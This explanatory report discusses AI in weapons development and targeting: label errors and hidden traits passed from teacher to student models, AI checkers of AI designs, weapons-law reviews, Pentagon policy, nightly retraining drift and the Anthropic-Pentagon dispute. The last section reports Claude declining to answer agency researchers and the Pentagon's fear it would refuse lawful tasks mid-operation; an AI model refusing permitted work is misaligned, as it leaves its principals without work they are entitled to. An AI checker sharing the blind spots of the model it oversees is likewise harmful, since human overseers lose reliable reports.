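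A contractor might use a large model to label a million road pictures, then train the small recogniser on a drone with those labels. If the large model labels muddy farm lorries as military, the small one will learn the same mistake. Mistakes inherited through bad labels are probably a much more common danger than anything hidden in lists of numbers. Engineers can look for them by having people independently label a random sample of the pictures, including some from places where the large model has never been used.

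The labels wouldn't reveal a trait passed on in the other way. The contractor could reduce the risk by using a teacher and a student from unrelated model families, since Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the two had different base models. It should also test the recogniser with the exact software and settings the drone will use in the field, and keep a record of which model produced which data, as the Pentagon now requires for AI-generated software. Without that record, an army that found a fault in the large model couldn't tell which weapons might have inherited it.

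If the large model also chooses the pictures, writes the training program and designs the tests, a person who approves each step without understanding it has specified very little. If people could no longer follow the reasoning behind the design, it would therefore also be harder to claim that they specified what the weapon does.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

Many people hope to use AI's designs without following its reasoning because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone told that the answer is 83 and 97 can check it with one multiplication. Likewise, for the bracket and the radio filter, software searches through a huge number of shapes, and an engineer checks the result with a known formula or a measurement.

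People can check a design this way if they can state exactly what they want and the check covers every condition that matters. This doesn't work for a requirement such as "the recogniser never mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier", because no number of test pictures can establish it. A mathematical proof could, but someone would first have to define an ambulance in terms of pixel values, which is the problem that led engineers to train a model. Checking a learned recogniser or controller can therefore be as hard as designing it, or harder.

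Designers already use AI as the first checker where a full check would be too slow. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes one network that proposes radio layouts and a second that predicts their behaviour and ranks them. When the search is large, even a very accurate checker can approve more bad designs than good ones. Suppose software tries a million layouts, of which 100 meet the specification, and the checking network approves all 100 but also approves one in every 1,000 bad layouts. It will approve about 1,000 bad layouts, so only 9% of the layouts it approves will meet the specification. The network is still useful because engineers can then check all 1,100 independently with a full simulation, which would have been too slow for the original million.

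Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tested whether a language model could read such layouts directly. They gave it patterns of up to 27 × 27 squares and no software tools, and had it predict how each would behave between 20 and 100 gigahertz. On 13 layouts, its predictions closely followed the shape of the simulated results but placed features about 16% too low in frequency, so a feature that belonged at 60 gigahertz would have appeared near 50. Zhou and Sengupta suggest using language models to help people interpret and debug these designs, which seems reasonable now that they have measured the error.

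They could measure it because they had a simulation based on physics. Nobody has a comparable tool for a plan of attack or the weights of a new recogniser. If such products become too large or complicated for people to review, another AI will have to check them, and people will need another way to judge that checker. They could plant known faults in a set of designs and count how many the checker finds, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fault they thought to plant. A checker from the same developer as the designing AI, trained on much of the same data, might also overlook the same faults.

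### Human checks at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and came to rely on simulations, inspections and smaller experiments to judge whether its existing weapons were safe and reliable. The laboratories that do this work, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have since begun using commercial AI. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer shared by scientists from all three. It said the work would include nuclear security, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Reviewing use cases controls which tasks people give the model but does not establish how a scientist should check a particular answer.

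The firmer check is a US legal requirement that predates these models. The director of each laboratory must assess every year whether the weapons in its care are safe and reliable, and whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any doubt. Each director must also appoint a red team of experts to challenge the assessment. The directors are responsible for their conclusions whether a person, a conventional simulation or a learned model did the supporting work.

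This arrangement gives the directors a good reason to demand evidence that they and the red team can follow, particularly because they can't settle a doubt with a routine test. It is less clear how well the arrangement would work if AI systems did most of the analysis and the red team used the same systems to challenge it. The directors would still sign the assessments, but the disagreement that the red team is legally meant to provide might disappear without anyone intending it.

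## What law and military policy require, and who answers for errors

US law makes the directors of the nuclear laboratories responsible for their yearly assessments. Most other weapons fall under more general rules, many of which were written before the AI existed. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains a large share of these rules, does not mention software. Each rule therefore needs a closer look to determine whether complying with it requires people to follow an AI's reasoning, only to foresee what the AI will do, or only to get good results.

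### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Russell Buchan, a professor of international law, gives the example of a soldier who fires into dense woodland. He says she probably breaks the rule if she fires blindly because she heard rustling, but probably doesn't if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. Her shots could hit the same people in both cases. The legality depends on what she had reason to believe, so good results alone don't make an attack lawful.

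A commander can still rely on measured performance. A commander who knows that a recogniser passed 3,000 trials in similar terrain has a reason to believe its next alarm. Without relevant tests, the commander has no such reason, even if every alarm that day turns out to be correct.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Both have to be forecast, so someone who sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers in a district for an hour must estimate beforehand who might be near whatever it attacks. The rule therefore requires the weapon to be predictable, and requires its reasoning to be legible only where a forecast would be useless otherwise.

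The duty to take precautions comes closest to requiring legibility. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to limit harm to civilians. Verifying a target means examining the grounds for that particular attack. What is feasible depends partly on the equipment. If a screen can show in two seconds that nobody has confirmed a building's military status since 2016, an officer who ignores the date can hardly claim to have done everything feasible. The duty may therefore become stricter as interpretability tools improve, though it is less clear that it requires an army to buy them.

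The Protocol also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a building such as a school or a house is not in military use. An officer can apply this presumption only if the software shows how uncertain its result is, though the officer doesn't need to follow the calculation. If the software merges two conflicting sensor reports into one mark on a map, the officer can't see that there is any doubt.

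### Whether using an opaque model breaks the law

Kwik and Van Engers argue that the law of armed conflict doesn't regulate opaque AI directly, but that using a fully opaque model could still violate it. They reason that opacity makes it harder to foresee what a model will do and to explain what it did. During development, a state needs both abilities to judge whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Before an attack, a commander needs to foresee the model's behavior to make the forecasts the law requires. After an error, investigators need to explain what the model did to find the cause and prevent another. Kwik and Van Engers urge states to build in interpretability early and to decide deliberately how much performance to give up for it.

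Good tests can help people predict before an attack how a recogniser will behave, but they can't explain afterwards why it behaved as it did. A recogniser with a relevant test record is not fully opaque in the sense that would make its use unlawful, so the conclusion that fully opaque weapons are unlawful covers fewer weapons than it may seem to.

Nathan Wood, who thinks explainability is useful mainly to engineers, also doubts that a lack of it is often a problem. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and Wood argued in 2024 that the AI in most of the others is simple enough to explain without special effort. That argument looks weaker now that the US military has used a language model to help choose targets.

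The campaign group Article 36 wants the law to require "explicability", which means that the people using a weapon could explain what leads it to apply force. Like Wood, the group does not expect troops to know how the machinery works. The two disagree about whether troops can learn what triggers the weapon from experience and test results, which may not be enough with a learned recogniser. A soldier who had watched the mud detector succeed a hundred times would sincerely but wrongly say that it attacks military vehicles. Explicability is a reasonable demand here, but a legal rule would have to state how accurate the soldier's account must be, since any short description of a learned model leaves something out.

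### How far a weapons review has to look inside

The group takes its name from Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The article binds more than 170 states, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 were known to carry out such reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol but review new weapons anyway. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy, not law.

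The article does not mention explanations, but Buchan argues that the reviewers' task requires some explanation. Lawyers need not be engineers, but they must understand a weapon's training and test results well enough to judge them. He warns that if nobody can explain why a weapon distinguishes so well between combatants and civilians, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". "Luck" is too strong for a recogniser that has passed thousands of independent trials, but whether the battlefield resembles the tests is still a matter of luck. This is also why William Boothby worries about right answers reached for the wrong reasons.

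Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence, stable surroundings or use under direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may conclude that the state can't use the weapon at all. On this account, an opaque weapon is not automatically unlawful.

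His example is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders. This works because a commander can observe speed, ground and weather, but it wouldn't work for a shortcut that nobody had noticed.

Legal reviews may also miss some of the most influential software. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan takes "means" to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He thinks this covers programs like Israel's Lavender, which marks people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets, even though humans make the final decisions. Software that only helps a ship to navigate would not count. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a separate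 program that ranks targets might escape the review that Buchan thinks the Protocol requires, although the strike on the school in Minab shows that serious errors can occur before anyone launches a weapon.

### What binds the Pentagon in practice

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 explicitly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The directive took effect in January 2023, and the Pentagon does not appear to have replaced it by November 2026. Tan (2026) was still calling for an update to the department's definitions in July 2026, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

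The clause is less demanding than it appears, because it requires only "appropriate" technologies, in proportion to the consequences of an unintended attack. It also does not define the relevant personnel, so an engineer who can explain the system might be enough. Operators must get an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This division of labour is close to the one Wood recommends.

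The approval procedure puts more weight on testing than on explainability. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The directive lists seven things for them to verify at each stage. Both lists include realistic testing but omit the explainability clause. The nearest equivalent is a check against the department's ethical principles, one of which is that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. A weapon with excellent test results could probably be approved even if it was poorly explained.

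The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, or to operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The waiver affects only the approval procedure, so the design clause still applies to those weapons, but fewer people would check that they comply.

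The department's general guidelines on responsible AI, six tenets in a 2021 memo, are even weaker. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review of how projects follow the tenets, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction, though the department has signalled that it expects people to implement it.

The GAO published its findings on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials about ten projects, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The answers show that a project can go ahead without meeting the guidelines, but ten answers are too few to establish how common these problems are across more than 300 projects.

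Staffing may matter more than the wording of the tenets. The division that helps teams apply them had permission in 2023 to hire ten people, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and clarify who oversees the work. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

The Pentagon has shortened the time lawyers have for some reviews. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, lawyers are expected to finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the required information. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

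Speed makes sense here because drones threaten bases now, and most of the targets are unmanned machines, which makes distinction easier than for a weapon that attacks vehicles on a road. A defensive system still has to avoid airliners, and its debris can fall on people. Whether ten days is enough depends mostly on what counts as the required information. Lawyers may have time to judge a good test report if they can insist on one before the ten days begin, but ten days won't be enough to run better tests if the report is poor.

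Hegseth has since issued a corrected version, dated 5 November, which requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes changes to who coordinates the legal reviews and where officials send them, but reports no change to the deadline. A lawyer who knows that a refusal will count as a risk has a reason to approve a doubtful system, and an explanation that nobody has written yet is easy to postpone.

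### Weapons that keep learning

Engineers usually fix a model's weights before troops receive it. They could instead set it to retrain in the field, for example every night on that day's labelled pictures, which would help an army whose enemy keeps repainting its vehicles. But after the first night, the troops would have a model that no reviewer had approved.

The road recogniser shows how this can go wrong by small steps. Suppose engineers have cured it of detecting mud by training it on 1,000 pictures in which each kind of vehicle appears equally often on mud and on tarmac. It gives the vehicle's shape, which is the right clue 80% of the time, a weight of ln(80/20) = 1.39, and gives the ground a weight of zero. A unit then takes it to a sector where 90% of the military vehicles are on mud and 90% of the civilian ones are on tarmac. Each night the unit adds 100 correctly labelled pictures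 and retrains the model on everything collected so far. After n nights, the share of pictures in which the ground is the right clue is

(500 + 90n) / (1,000 + 100n)

After ten nights this is 70%, and the ground's weight is ln(70/30) = 0.85. The weight rises to 1.19 after 20 nights and 1.40 after 31, when it slightly exceeds the weight of the shape. The recogniser is then detecting mud again, because the ground determines the output whenever the two clues disagree.

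The unit would probably be pleased that accuracy in its sector had just risen from 80% to 90%. If the unit then moved to a region where nine in ten tanks stayed on paved roads, the recogniser would miss 90% of the tanks there.

Lawyers disagree about when an AI weapon needs another legal review. Buchan thinks a material change turns an old weapon into a new one. Making a drone lighter to save fuel wouldn't count, but altering defensive software so that it attacks an enemy's network would. He rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously. Australia, by contrast, plans to extend the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, targets or surroundings take a weapon substantially outside what officials approved. It also requires testing after changes, and monitoring to detect when more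 testing is needed.

In the example, the 31st update is material even though it changes the weight by less than 0.02. A lawyer who looked only at the size of each change would have no reason to single out that update. Buchan's rule can work for a weapon like this only if someone measures its behaviour after every update, which is already much of what Australia proposes.

Repeated reviews in the field are one possible remedy. Buchan accepts that a commander can conduct a review with a legal adviser. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, thought a legal adviser's opinion could replace a formal review. But Buchan doubts that people on a battlefield will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or be able to reach people who do. Some will also lack expertise in other relevant law, such as human rights law.

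A field review would therefore have to be narrow. The unit could check that it was still using the weapon in the approved conditions, and run each update on a fixed set of test pictures from the original reviewers. A hundred clear pictures of tanks on tarmac would be enough to reveal the fault after the 31st update, because the recogniser would miss all of them. The unit could then return to the previous version and report the fault. It should not be able to approve a new type of target or terrain alone. Freezing the weights in the field and retraining at home would be safer, but the troops would wait longer for each improvement.

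### Tracing responsibility for an unforeseen error

Suppose no such test is done, and on the 40th night the recogniser misclassifies a farm lorry on a muddy track as a military vehicle, and a drone kills the driver. The developer built what the contract described. The reviewer approved a version that relied on shape. The commander used the drone in the conditions the reviewer had listed, and the operator followed the training.

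Probably none of them is criminally liable. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody meant to kill the driver. A commander can also be liable for failing to prevent crimes he should have known his forces were committing, but a drone can't commit a crime, so this rule applies only if a person under his command did.

Additional Protocol I makes a state that is party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation where appropriate if it breaks the rules. No guilty individual has to be found. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not break the rules, in which case the driver's family may have no legal claim.

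The developer knew that the model would retrain and was best placed to predict how. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that only it knew about. With a learned model, the government may have specified the data and the tests, but nobody specified the rule that the model learned, so a court might have to decide whether the specification was precise enough.

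The reviewer could have demanded fixed weights or a test after each update, and was wrong not to ask what retraining might do. The commander had less technical information but was responsible for learning the limits on the weapon's use and keeping within them. The operator had the least chance of foreseeing the error, and could fairly be blamed only for missing or ignoring something visible at the time, such as a warning on the screen or hay bales on the back of the lorry.

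Whether the error was predictable therefore depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have predicted which night the recogniser would change or which lorry it would misidentify, but anyone who knew that it retrained every night without a test could have predicted that it might get worse. The people who proposed and approved that arrangement are responsible for taking the risk, even though they didn't foresee the death. Holding them responsible seems fairer than looking for the last person to press a button, who had less time and less information. Directive 3000.09 states that personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI, but not how to divide the responsibility between them.

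Some errors would still come from faults that no reasonable test or inspection could have revealed. Armies already accept this risk with ordinary equipment, as when a missile goes astray because of a hidden crack in a fin. Engineers can find the crack afterwards and check every other fin, but they may never learn why an opaque model failed, and every drone that carries the model could fail in the same way. A sensible rule would require an army to stop using the model in similar conditions until it had found the cause or shown by new tests that a replacement did not have the fault.

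Investigators also need records to determine what part anyone played in an error. The records that the Pentagon's 2026 software instruction requires would help, but for a model that retrains in the field each night, investigators would also need every night's weights and training pictures.

### What states want from a treaty

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for restrictions on the rest. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a recogniser that people only partly understand, so negotiators would still have to agree on how much understanding is enough.

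China has proposed a much narrower ban. Its 2022 working paper describes unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. The proposal addresses learning after fielding more directly than most. But a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to be unacceptable, so a state could avoid the ban by adding a way to switch the weapon off. The ban would also not cover a weapon that uses an opaque model with fixed weights, because the model would not learn after fielding.

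The United States prefers to rely on existing law, national reviews and its own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has written explainability into its own directive but opposes new rules that would bind all states. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia and Israel also opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 states wanted a treaty quickly.

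States debated these positions in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the negotiations.

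After overnight talks, the members agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded states that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 of them had called for negotiations.

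The outcome puts no new duty on any army. After more than ten years of discussion, the members have finally agreed to write a document, but they could finish in 2028 with one that isn't binding. Even a binding document would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell by looking at a drone whether its operators understand it or whether its model is still the one that reviewers approved. States would have to show one another test results, software versions and perhaps models, and most keep even their legal reviews secret.

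### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about who decides whether an AI is reliable enough for a weapon. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract terms did not allow the military to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, and that the company thought current models were too unreliable for this use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept all lawful uses. In March 2026 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from the department's contracts.

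The Pentagon also questioned Claude's reliability, fearing that it would refuse to act. The government's evidence included a case in which Claude declined to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon warned that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

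On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security tasks. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under the statute. They ruled on whether the department's fear was reasonable and did not have to find that Claude could choose targets safely.

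Some of the record favours Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the company later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government work, once it was deployed, but the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. In August a federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different statute.

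Claude might attack the wrong vehicle on one occasion and refuse a lawful request on another, so both sides could be right about the model, and a commander needs to be able to predict both failures. Keeping a person in charge of each attack would reduce both dangers, since that person could reject a bad target or carry on without the software. The Pentagon can reasonably object that elected governments and their commanders, not a supplier, should set the limits on lawful force. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses and shouldn't sell it for a task it expects the model to do badly. Tests that both sides accept would help settle how reliable the model is, but the Pentagon's test manual, as issued, doesn't cover generative AI.

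Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.
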